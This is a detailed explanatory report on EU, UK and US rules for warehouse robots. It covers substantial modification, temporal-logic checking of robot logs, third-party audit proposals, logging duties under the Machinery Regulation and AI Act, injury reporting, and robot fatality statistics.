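The old Machinery Directive indicated that a substantial modification could require a new CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU requirements, but it gave little guidance on what counted. Murphy (2026), in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, describes companies and national bodies left to judge for themselves. The European Union regulation defines the term. A modification is substantial only if all of these are true:

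- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A few changes to an AMR illustrate how the definition works on a literal reading:

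| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| A technician replaces a brake with an identical one | No, this is a repair |
| The maker releases a navigation update that it planned for | No, because the maker planned it |
| An integrator adds a tall rack, and the robot now needs ballast to stay upright | Yes, if the maker did not foresee the rack |
| A site raises the top speed above the maker's limit and connects a longer-range scanner to the safety controller | Yes, if the higher speed increases the risk |
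| A site shrinks a protective field to avoid nuisance stops | Probably not |

The last case, shrinking the field, could easily be the most dangerous change in the table. Yet it seems to fall outside the definition, because restoring the old field needs no new guard and no extra stability. The Regulation deals with it elsewhere, by requiring makers to set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment and to design the controls so that neither operators nor the machine itself, while learning, can make changes that could be hazardous. An auditor who asks only whether a modification was substantial could therefore miss a serious change.

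The word "foreseen" will probably cause the most argument. A maker could describe future updates so broadly that almost any new model counts as planned. According to the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions, a working group will examine substantial modification as part of its review of the official guide to the old directive. Until clearer guidance exists, a careful auditor would ask for the description of planned updates that the maker wrote before the update in question, and check whether it sets actual limits.

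A company that makes a substantial modification takes on a manufacturer's duties. It has to prepare the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the machine complies. For most machines it can do the assessment itself. Machine learning that performs a safety function always needs assessment by a notified body, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), so an integrator who retrofits a learned person detector as the robot's safety stop would probably need that assessment too.

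Murphy, an in-house lawyer at Pilz, takes these duties to cover only the modification and its effects on the rest of the machine. The text of the Regulation looks broader, because it applies the duties to the modified machine and narrows them where the change affects only one machine within a larger assembly. An integrator who relied on Murphy's reading could end up with an incomplete file. Importers and distributors face a lower threshold, since they become manufacturers if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected".

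When a company decides that a change is not substantial, the auditor should expect a short written reason stating which condition the change does not meet. The auditor should also compare the robot's current state with the approved one, because ten edits may each look harmless compared with the previous version and still add up.

### Checking a log against a rule

Auditors cannot read millions of log entries, but software can check them if someone writes the rules precisely enough. Signal temporal logic, one language for such rules, combines conditions on measured values with time limits and can express "always", "eventually within 5 seconds" and "until". The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that a rule in this language can also produce a score, called its robustness, which measures the margin by which the robot kept or broke the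 rule.

Suppose a site limits an AMR to 0.3 m/s whenever a person is within 2 m. The rule can be written G(d < 2 → v ≤ 0.3), where d is the distance to the person in metres, v is the robot's speed in m/s, and G means "at all times". The log contains three readings taken with a person 1.2 m away.

| Reading | Speed (m/s) | Margin (0.3 − speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
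| 3 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

The score for an "always" rule is the lowest margin over the period, as defined in *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022). The score is −0.04, which is negative, so the robot broke the rule. The average margin is +0.01, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have passed the robot.

The size of the score needs careful interpretation because it mixes metres with metres per second. The rule means "either the person is at least 2 m away, or the speed is at most 0.3 m/s", and the software scores an "or" by taking the larger of the two margins. If the person had stood 1.99 m away during the third reading, the distance margin would have been −0.01, and the score for that reading would have been −0.01 instead of −0.04. Two breaches at the same speed can therefore get different scores.

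The rule may also be too strict. If a worker walks up to a robot driving at 1 m/s, the robot breaks the rule immediately, because it needs time to slow down. A fairer version would give the robot one second to do so: G(d < 2 → F[0,1](v ≤ 0.3)), where F[0,1] means "at some point within one second". But a robot that dips below 0.3 m/s for an instant and speeds up again could pass, so the rule's author would have to add that it stays slow.

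If the robot never detected a worker, the software will report a pass. A pass is much more informative if the auditor knows how often the rule applied and can compare that number with an independent source, such as a ceiling camera. A log that stores one reading per second could also miss a short burst of speed.

### Scoring robots in a study

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of scoring on robots whose internal workings the evaluator cannot see. In its method, regulators write the safety rules and check the robot's recorded movements, and designers use the results to improve the robot.

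The researchers trained one controller to drive in the video game Mario Kart and another to steer a TurtleBot3, a small research robot, past obstacles to a target. They translated each rule by hand into signal temporal logic and collected 100 simulated runs per model, a number their checking software could handle. The designers then changed the training rewards, for example by penalising speeding more heavily, and the researchers scored the retrained models.

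The total robustness value is the sum of the scores from all 100 runs. The largest robustness value, despite its name, is the lowest score from any run, so it describes the worst case. The table gives the total divided by 100.

| Rule | Runs that passed, before → after | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: keep to the speed limit | 30 → 83 | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 time steps | 8 → 99 | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 |
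| Kart: finish a lap in time | 86 → 100 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0 → 1 |
| TurtleBot3: no long, sharp turns | 9 → 36 | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| TurtleBot3: reach the target in time | 18 → 54 | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| TurtleBot3: do not linger near obstacles | 45 → 67 | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 |

Retraining improved the pass rate for every rule, but the percentages in the abstract make some gains sound larger than they are. The "300% increase" in runs without sharp turns is a rise from 9 to 36 runs out of 100, so the retrained robot still broke that rule in 64.

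Average scores alone are also poor guides. Before retraining, the kart broke the speed limit in 70 of 100 runs, but its average score on that rule was just below zero because the margin in the other 30 runs almost exactly offset the violations. The published total for the track rule, −1,740, is what eight passes and 92 failures would give if every pass scored 1 and every failure −19. Such a score adds nothing to the pass rate, and cannot distinguish a kart that stayed off the track slightly too long from one that never came back.

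The worst score is more useful to a safety auditor. On the track rule it stayed at −19 although 99 runs passed, because the one remaining failure scored as badly as any earlier one. *ROVER*, the retitled revision of Sanano and colleagues' paper, adds the average score of the failed runs, which can get worse while the pass rate improves. On a new rule about accelerating out of sharp turns, passes rose from 87 to 95, but the average failed run's score fell from −1.56 to −2.13.

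The study's conditions were very different from a warehouse's. The obstacles stood still, and none of the rules involved a person. The researchers also trained the new models on rewards that reflected the rules, then tested them in the same settings, so the scores give little indication of how the models would perform elsewhere. Even the perfect lap-time result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. In the physical test, the TurtleBot3 drove at half speed in a quarter of the simulated area. The retrained model took a smoother path than the original, but the robot turned more often than it had in simulation.

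The revised paper says its method does not yet address rare events, or how much of the robot's range of situations the runs cover. It also lists as limitations the slow exchanges between regulators and designers and the ambiguity of translating rules by hand. The two versions of the paper show this ambiguity. One gives the kart's speed limit as 900 metres per minute and the other as 90 km/h, which is two-thirds higher, yet the worst scores are identical. If a site made a similar mistake with a real speed limit, the software would still produce scores that look normal, so somebody has to check the translation against the site rule and sign it.

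The method needs only the robot's recorded movements, not access to the maker's software, so auditors could apply it to operation records without asking the maker to retrain anything.

### Who should do the auditing?

Falco and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine highly automated systems in much the way that accounting firms examine company finances. Auditors would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into rules with a yes-or-no answer, and check the system against them. The proposal rests on three principles, which fit warehouse robots fairly well:

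- **Assessments** identify the risks before anyone uses the system, and revisit the assumptions as a learning system drifts away from them. A warehouse would use the maker's safety file and its own site assessment.
- **Audit trails** record what the system did and the circumstances, so that investigators can examine failures and near misses. The robots' operation records would provide part of the trail.
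- **Adherence** means compliance with the rules of the place and industry where the system runs, such as national workplace law.

The group included academics, officials from NASA and Singapore, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. It expected insurers, courts and government agencies to create the demand for audits. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that the proposal does not call for government mandates, but the paper is less definite. It favours incentives while the technology is young, though it acknowledges that lawmakers could impose penalties.

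The paper starts from the problem of cost, arguing that earlier governance principles were often impractical because they cost too much to apply and enforce. It argues that a single audit could supply managers, insurers and lawmakers with the same information, and that tax benefits could cover some of the expense. It concedes that a separate oversight board for each industry would multiply the number of regulators, but considers smaller and more agile boards worth the money in the long run. The paper gives no estimate of what an audit would cost. Its main precedent is the financial audit of publicly traded companies, which can spread the expense over far more revenue than a warehouse with ten robots has. Its stated focus is major organisations and life-critical uses, and it leaves each industry to decide which systems need auditing.

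Companies may also refuse access because logs and model details reveal trade secrets. Under the proposal, the independent auditor would see the confidential material and protect the company from "excess transparency". That is reasonable for the audit itself, but the paper also proposes mandatory public disclosure of anonymous accident data. This would go further than aviation, where the public sees only analyses of combined data. Warehouse robot data would be hard to keep anonymous. If only two companies in a country use a certain humanoid, removing the company's name from an accident report would do little to hide which one had the accident.

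Auditor independence is also a problem, because a company that pays for its audit can choose a lenient firm. Falco and colleagues suggest licensing auditors and punishing misconduct with fines or loss of the licence. They admit that auditors of automated systems currently risk little more than their reputation. They cite Enron, whose 2001 collapse involved accounting fraud, as an exception in an otherwise trusted system of financial audit.

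Yes-or-no rules make the auditor's decision easier to check, but they don't show how far a robot was from the limit. A robot that exceeded the 0.3 m/s limit by 0.04 m/s and one that exceeded it by a full metre per second would both be non-compliant. If the audit report also included the worst score and the number of times the rule applied, the site could decide which robot to take out of service first.

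## What does EU law require robots to record?

Auditors can compare a robot with its approved state only if someone recorded what changed. European product law has so far left most of that to makers and their customers. From 20 January 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive, makers will have to build some of this recording into every new machine.

Robots that reached the market under the old directive before that date can stay in use without the new logs. If a warehouse buys ten AMRs in 2026 and ten more in 2028, the law will require logs only from the second ten. A company that substantially modifies one of the older robots would probably have to add logging.

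### Three recording duties

The duties are in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, in section 1.1.9 on protection against corruption and section 1.2.1 on control systems.

| What the machine must record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of any intervention in the software, and of any change to the software or its configuration (1.1.9) | All | No period given |
| A tracing log of interventions and of safety-software versions uploaded after sale (1.2.1) | All | Five years after the upload |
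| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems (1.2.1) | Those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

The evidence of changes has to cover "legitimate or illegitimate" interventions, so a maker's routine update must leave a trace just as a hacker's change would. A line with the time and type of change might be enough, since the trace doesn't need to include a name, a reason or an approval. An auditor could then establish that someone changed a protective field at 06:12, but would need the site's own records to find out who did it and whether anyone had approved it.

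The five-year retention period starts when someone uploads a software version. A technician can shrink a protective field without uploading any software, and the text sets no separate start date for that case, so a cautious maker would keep each entry for five years from the change. A version uploaded in March 2028 may still be running in 2034, after the retention period for its log entry has ended. The robot would still have to identify the version, because that duty has no time limit, but it might have no record of when it was uploaded.

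The one-year duty is the most demanding, partly because the Regulation doesn't define "data on the safety related decision-making process". A camera-based safety system that checks 30 images a second for 16 hours a day makes about 630 million decisions a year. Storing a 100-byte result for each decision would take 63 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Storing a 100-kilobyte image with each result would take about 63 terabytes. Most makers will prefer to store only the results, but an authority would need the images to tell a wrong "no person" result from a correct one.

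A scanner that loses its event memory at every restart, as SICK's does, cannot keep this data by itself. If the one-year duty covers the robot, the maker will have to copy the data somewhere else.

### Which robots are "self-evolving"?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The word could cover only machines that continue to learn after sale, or any machine whose behaviour comes from training, including a person detector that stopped learning before release.

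Parts of the text support the narrow reading. Makers have to assess hazards that could arise from the "intended evolution" of such a machine's behaviour, and a frozen model doesn't evolve. But makers have good reasons not to let a safety function learn on the warehouse floor, so on the narrow reading the one-year log would cover very few robots. It would also leave out the frozen detectors that assessors already struggle to evaluate.

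IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations, including FEM, which represents makers of materials-handling equipment, complained to the European Commission that the meaning was still unsettled. IBF's summary applies the five-year log to self-evolving machines, whereas the consolidated text applies it to every control system.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that will cover AI. The Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, describes the guide as unfinished and not legally binding, so a court could interpret the Regulation differently.

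### What the law would require from one robot

The hypothetical AMR that stopped for a worker in aisle 12 had a learned navigation system and a conventional safety scanner. If a maker sold it after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation would require only some of the entries in its log.

| Entry | Required? |
|---|---|
| Someone loaded safety configuration A41F | Yes, probably for five years |
| Someone installed software version 5.2.1 | Evidence of the change, yes. The five-year log covers the version only if it is safety software |
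| The scanner detected an object at 1.3 m and switched off the safety output | For one year, if the robot counts as self-evolving |
| The AI layer detected a person at 1.7 m and planned a detour | No, because navigation is not a safety function here |
| Speed, position and battery level | No, unless the safety system used them in its decision |
| Supervisor S-04 cleared the robot for aisle 12 | No |
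| Operator O-22 checked the aisle and released the restart | Probably not, because a restart does not change the software |

If the maker used its person detector as the safety stop, the detector's decisions would fall under the one-year duty, at least on the broad reading of "self-evolving". Most makers keep learned perception out of the safety function, so the Regulation does not require them to log the decisions that brought the robot close to the worker.

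### Who may ask for the logs

Only a "competent national authority" can demand the five-year and one-year logs, and it must give reasons. For machinery this is normally the market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale and in some countries is the labour inspectorate. The logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms to Annex III.

The Machinery Regulation therefore gives insurers, private auditors and injured workers no right to the logs, although other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive and the Data Act, may help them. The text leaves unclear whether "exclusively" also bars the maker from using the data for anything else, such as improving the robot. The word more plausibly limits only the purpose of the legal duty, since makers already use fault data for maintenance. Section 1.1.9 has no such restriction, so the evidence of software changes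 seems open to wider use.

The one-year period is short for accident investigations. If a robot injures someone on 1 March 2027, the maker's system may delete that day's decision data on 1 March 2028. Section 1.2.1 does not extend the period after an accident, so an authority that learns of the injury late may find that the data has been deleted.

The log may also be on a server that the warehouse controls. The Regulation requires the maker to design a machine that keeps its data, but it doesn't forbid the warehouse from altering or deleting that data.

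An authority can also ask for documents. The maker must keep the technical documentation for at least 10 years and must hand over source code or programming logic if the authority needs it to check conformity. Everyone involved must protect trade secrets in this material unless disclosure is in the public interest.

### The remote supervisor

The Machinery Regulation has extra requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which includes AMRs. Depending on the risk assessment, each machine must work inside an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely and give it a few commands.

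The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position. These orders must be possible only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. The robot must give the supervisor complete and accurate information about its operation and alert them to danger. Its own control system must carry out the safety functions, whatever the supervisor orders. Someone who steers a robot from a distance is legally a driver, and separate rules on remote control apply.

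A robot that needs the supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but the connection apparently has to stay available. Read literally, the rule would require a robot to stop if its link to the fleet software failed.

None of these provisions requires a recording. The supervisor must receive an alert about a dangerous situation, but the robot doesn't have to store the alert, the time it arrived or the supervisor's response. If a supervisor restarts a robot remotely and it hits someone, there may be no record of what was on the supervisor's screen, even though the Regulation requires that the supervisor be able to see the area.

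### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Most robots need no notified body. The exceptions are in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AMR with a bought-in conventional scanner | The maker |
| Conventional safety scanner sold separately | The maker, if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. Otherwise a notified body |
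| Self-evolving machine-learning safety component sold separately | Always a notified body |
| AMR with its own built-in self-evolving safety system | A notified body, but only for that system |

The maker of a learned safety system can choose between three procedures. The notified body can examine the design and a specimen, and the maker then keeps production in line with that design. The notified body can instead approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system. It can also examine a single machine, which suits one-off installations.

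The CE mark on a robot with a built-in learned safety system will carry the number of the notified body, which was required to examine only the learned system. The brakes and the lifting mechanism may have had no outside assessment, though a buyer could easily assume that the body examined the whole robot.

Makers of conventional scanners may also need a notified body if the standards are late. EN 50742, the planned standard on protection against corruption, covers both 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. In April 2026 the standards organisations aimed to publish it in October, and the European Commission would then have to cite it officially before January 2027. Otherwise, scanner makers might have no harmonised standard for the new software requirements and could not rely on self-assessment.

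Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. The expert group addressed this gap with a supplementary certificate, for which the notified body examines only the cybersecurity or AI aspects.

### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly alongside the laws in Section A of that list, but almost none of them apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B.

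*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. A learned safety stop can still be high-risk, but the only parts of the AI Act that now apply to it are the classification rule, an article on testing in real-world conditions and some closing provisions. The rules on supervised test environments will also apply once machinery law contains equivalent requirements.

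The text supports published accounts that the change removed machinery from the directly applicable rules until the Commission adopts a delegated act, a measure that amends technical parts of a law. Other accounts describe the change as a postponement of the machinery duties to August 2028.

The confusion probably arises because Regulation 2026/1744 uses 2 August 2028 for two purposes. The AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply that day to AI in products listed in Annex I. Machinery is still on that list, so the date appears to cover robots, but Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products in Section B, which includes machinery, from those requirements. The same date is the deadline by which the Commission's delegated acts, which will add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, must apply.

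Older summaries may also reflect an earlier stage of the legislation. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains members' March amendments to a proposal whose title mentions the AI Act and an aviation regulation but not the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What applies to robots and their software |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its logs and the outside assessment of learned safety systems |
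| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as some software that manages workers |
| 2 August 2028, at the latest | New machinery requirements for high-risk AI, through delegated acts |

The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 amended three of its articles, on essential requirements, standards and delegated powers, but did not change the date of application or the rules on notified bodies. Industry associations had asked to delay the requirements on corruption and control systems until 11 December 2027, but in April 2026 the European Commission foresaw no such delay.

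If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machinery. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by two more. An act that reaches them after 2 April 2028 might therefore miss the deadline, and robots would remain subject only to the January 2027 rules.

### The AI Act's logs as a model

The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) and its articles on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 12, on logging, is therefore the likely model for future robot records. Regulation 2026/1744 did not change the wording of Article 12.

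Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the user during operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system.

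| | Machinery Regulation: decision data | AI Act: logs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Safety-related decisions | Events relevant to risk, monitoring and operation |
| Who must keep it | The maker must build the machine to keep it | Provider and user, each for the logs it controls |
| Minimum period | One year | Six months |
| Purpose | To show conformity when an authority asks | Everyday monitoring as well as oversight |

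The AI Act has a wider purpose than the Machinery Regulation. If a detector's confidence drops every afternoon when the sun shines through the loading doors, Article 12 suggests that the drop should be logged so that the maker and the warehouse can act on it. Under the Machinery Regulation's existing duty, the same data could go unread until an authority requested it.

Article 12 of the AI Act is vague about which events to log. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include when each use started and ended and who checked the result. A similar list for robots might include when each operating mode started and ended and who took over control, but the Commission doesn't have to write one.

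Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, which was a draft international standard in 2025, covers only AI system logging. Drafts can still change, and complying with one doesn't give a maker the legal presumption of conformity, which requires an official citation of the finished standard. The European Commission (2025) has asked for machinery standards on AI-powered safety features that build on the AI Act's standards. Until machinery has its own standards, Regulation 2026/1744 lets makers rely on the AI Act's standards once these have been cited.

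The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines how much of a robot the new logs will cover. The definition now excludes AI that only optimises performance or provides convenience, but still includes AI whose failure would endanger people. A maker could argue that its route planner only improves efficiency, because the scanner will stop the robot if the planner fails. An authority could reply that a planner that keeps sending robots close to people does endanger them. If the maker is right, the law still won't require robots to record the planner's decisions after 2028.

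### The case for the change, and the objections

The argument for moving machinery to separate rules is that makers would otherwise have faced two overlapping sets. A person detector based on machine learning would have needed to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, with different logging periods and purposes for the same decisions. Regulation 2026/1744 cites this overlap and the particular nature of machinery, and it requires the new machinery rules to give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, emphasises that the Act's technical obligations will no longer apply to machinery. How much protection workers keep will depend largely on how the Commission writes the delegated acts.

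IBF Solutions reports that industry associations put compliance at more than €1 million per platform architecture, with extra costs of up to €5 million for certain manufacturers. These figures concern the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, so they don't show how much a maker saves by leaving the AI Act. The associations also have an obvious interest in high estimates.

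In the main trade-union objection, the European Trade Union Confederation argued in November 2025 that delaying outside assessment of AI safety functions would create uncertainty and put more non-compliant machines on the market. It added that the hazards of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies that had not yet prepared would not prepare if given more time. In March 2026 the industry associations dropped their request to delay the AI provisions, without giving a reason.

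The move to Section B leaves outside assessment in place, but workers lose the protections in Article 26, which covers organisations that use AI. The delegated acts must reflect the provider's duties but need not reflect that article. It would have required employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation concerns how makers design and build machines, so duties on a warehouse operator would fit awkwardly there. The Regulation does let member states protect people who use machinery through national rules, provided these don't require changes to the machine. A country could therefore require warehouses to keep robot logs, but warehouses in neighbouring countries might have no such duty.

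### Software that assigns work to people

The carve-out covers AI in machinery, but some warehouse software is high-risk because of how it manages workers. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act (not Annex III of the Machinery Regulation) include allocating tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. Regulation 2026/1744 left this entry unchanged, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply in full to such software from 2 December 2027, even if it also manages a fleet of robots.

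Fleet software that decides which robot collects a pallet is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. Software that sends a worker to a distant aisle because she has been walking faster than her colleagues almost certainly is. Software that sends whichever worker is nearest is harder to classify, since a person's position at one moment is hardly a trait but may count as behaviour. Providers can also claim an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, unless the system profiles people.

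The high-risk rules apply to a system sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Warehouse software is updated often, so disputes will be about which updates count as significant.

If one program directs both robots and workers, its records can fall under two laws. Suppose the software sends a worker into aisle 12 because of her picking speed, and a robot with a learned safety stop hits her there. The AI Act governs the log of why she was sent there, and the Machinery Regulation governs the data on why the robot did not stop. The employer might lawfully delete the log after six months, but the robot's data must be kept for a year. An investigator who arrives in the eighth month could then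 examine the safety stop's decision, but could not find out why the worker was in the aisle.

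## What must be reported after an injury, and what do the reports leave out?

EU law lets robot data stay with the maker or the warehouse until an authority requests it. After an injury, the employer has to contact the authority, and the employer's report is often the first thing an inspector reads. US rules don't require that report to mention that a robot was involved.

### What a US employer has to report

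OSHA has no standard specific to robots (OSHA, *Robotics*). Inspectors rely on general rules about machine guarding, walking surfaces and lockout (cutting a machine's power and locking it off before anyone repairs it). Where no rule fits, they can use the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from serious recognised hazards. Inspectors may also base citations on the industrial robot chapter of OSHA's technical manual, although it isn't a rule, according to the law firm article Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*.

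Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety* says a citation requires that a rule or the General Duty Clause applies, that the employer violated it, that a hazard existed and that workers were exposed to it. A robot's operation record can help show exposure. If the robot's scanner logged people entering its protective field 60 times a week, the employer could hardly argue that nobody worked near the robot.

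The deadlines are in *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The wording dates from 2014 and was still in force on 16 July 2026.

| Outcome | Deadline | Reportable only if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 8 hours | Within 30 days of the incident |
| In-patient admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours | Within 24 hours of the incident |

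The time allowed for reporting starts when the employer, or someone acting for it, learns of the outcome and that it was work-related. The employer must give the establishment's name, the place and time, the type of event, the number and names of the people hurt, a contact person and a brief description, for which "Robot struck employee in aisle 12" would probably be enough.

Whether an employer must notify OSHA of an injury depends on the treatment as well as the harm. A lost fingertip counts even without bone loss, but a hospital stay only for observation or tests doesn't. If a robot breaks a worker's ankle and the hospital puts on a cast and sends her home, the employer doesn't have to notify OSHA.

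The employer normally has to record the injury. Employers keep a log (Form 300), a report on each case (Form 301) and an annual summary (Form 300A) for five years after the end of the year they cover. OSHA exempts most companies with no more than 10 employees from this paperwork, but not from the 8-hour and 24-hour reports. Form 301 has questions about what the worker was doing, what happened and what object caused the harm, but none about software or operating mode. An employer would have to keep the form for an injury in March 2027 until the end of 2032, but the robot's scanner would probably have overwritten its scans of the accident long before then.

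### The same broken ankle in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR), reporting duties depend more on the injury itself. Employers must report deaths and a list of specified injuries, including most fractures, without delay and send a full report within 10 days. They have 15 days to report an injury that keeps someone from their normal work for more than seven days.

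In the EU, a 1989 directive on workplace safety requires employers to list accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days. It also requires them to report accidents to the authorities under national law, so forms and deadlines differ between countries. The Machinery Regulation separately requires manufacturers to inform the authorities immediately if they have reason to believe that a machine they sold presents a risk.

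| Duty | Does the broken ankle need a report? |
|---|---|
| US employer | No, only an entry in the injury records |
| UK employer | Yes, as a specified injury |
| EU employer | National law decides, but the accident goes on the list if she is unfit for more than three working days |
| EU maker | Only if the maker has reason to believe that the robot presents a risk |

The maker's duty to report an accident depends on what it believes about its product. If it blames the accident on a zone that the warehouse drew badly, it may conclude that it has nothing to report, even if ten other customers have drawn their zones the same way.

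That could change by August 2028, the deadline for the EU's new machinery requirements on high-risk AI. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rule that providers report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies.

RIDDOR also covers some events in which nobody is hurt, which it calls dangerous occurrences. One is the overturning of lifting equipment, so a UK warehouse would probably have to report an automated forklift that tipped over in an empty aisle. It wouldn't have to report an AMR that stopped 5 cm from someone's leg.

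### One AGV injury, field by field

*Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* summarises an OSHA accident record. It appears in The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, with links to its sources. An employee was working on one AGV when a second drove up and struck his leg with its forks.

| Field | What the summary gives | What a safety engineer could do with it |
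|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 12 June 2021, 9:30 a.m. | Find the matching event data, if someone saved it and the vehicle's clock was right |
| Location | Not established | Nothing |
| Injury | Broken leg, hospital treatment | Judge the severity |
| Machine | "AGV" | Nothing, without the maker and model |
| Software version | Absent | Cannot find other vehicles with the same software |
| Operating mode | Absent | Cannot tell whether the AGV was driving itself |
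| Zone settings | Absent | Cannot tell whether the area was closed to traffic |
| Hours run | Absent | Cannot calculate an injury rate |

The way to prevent another such injury depends on the missing details. If the second AGV was driving itself and its protective field didn't cover the tips of the forks, its scanner needs a different field or a better position. If the field was adequate but the employee was doing repairs in an open lane, the site needs a procedure for closing lanes. If a colleague was driving the AGV by hand, neither change would help much.

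The OSHA inspector may have established all of this, since an inspection file can hold far more than a public summary. Some investigators also publish detailed reports. *Robotics in the Workplace*, from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, directs readers to fatality investigations by NIOSH and its state partners. In one, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. These investigations cover deaths, so the many nonfatal injuries rarely get the same attention.

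A register can't fill the gap by itself. The Machine Record accepts a case if it has one document from a regulator or court, or two independent news sources. That standard is sensible, but it leaves out injuries that never reached a regulator, a court or the news, so two companies with the same number of injuries could have very different numbers of entries.

### Why 41 deaths don't give a death rate

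For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) looked for robot deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries. The census had no separate code for robots, so he searched its accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "AGV", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years.

Layne thinks the method probably missed some deaths. The search could have missed a description that called the machine a "manipulator" or an "AMR". NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is 20 more deaths in two fewer years, so the total seems to depend heavily on how researchers search and what they count as a robot.

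Thirty-four of the 41 deaths involved stationary robots, and seven involved mobile robots, which are now spreading through warehouses. In 32 cases the robot hit the person while moving under its own power, and in 24 someone was doing maintenance on it. Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 73% of cases from the second half of the period, up from 42% in the first. This does not necessarily mean that maintenance became more dangerous, because the descriptions also became more detailed. The share that gave the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%.

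The deaths were spread evenly, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. The study can't give a death rate because the census doesn't count robots or hours of contact with them. If the number of robots in use had quadrupled between the two halves, deaths per robot would have fallen by about 70%. If the newer robots also spent more time close to people, the risk per hour of contact would have fallen even more.

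Dividing accident counts by even a rough estimate of the number of robots in use can change how industries compare. The Korean study *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. It attributes this concentration to manufacturers using 89% of industrial robots. However, manufacturers had 96% of the accidents, or roughly three times as many per robot as other industries. That ratio is still crude, because a welding robot and a robot in a hospital store room expose people to different hazards for different lengths of time.

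Researchers who study less severe injuries also have to read descriptions. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) searched an insurance database by keyword. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analysed the descriptions in OSHA's severe injury reports and found a need for more structured and detailed descriptions.

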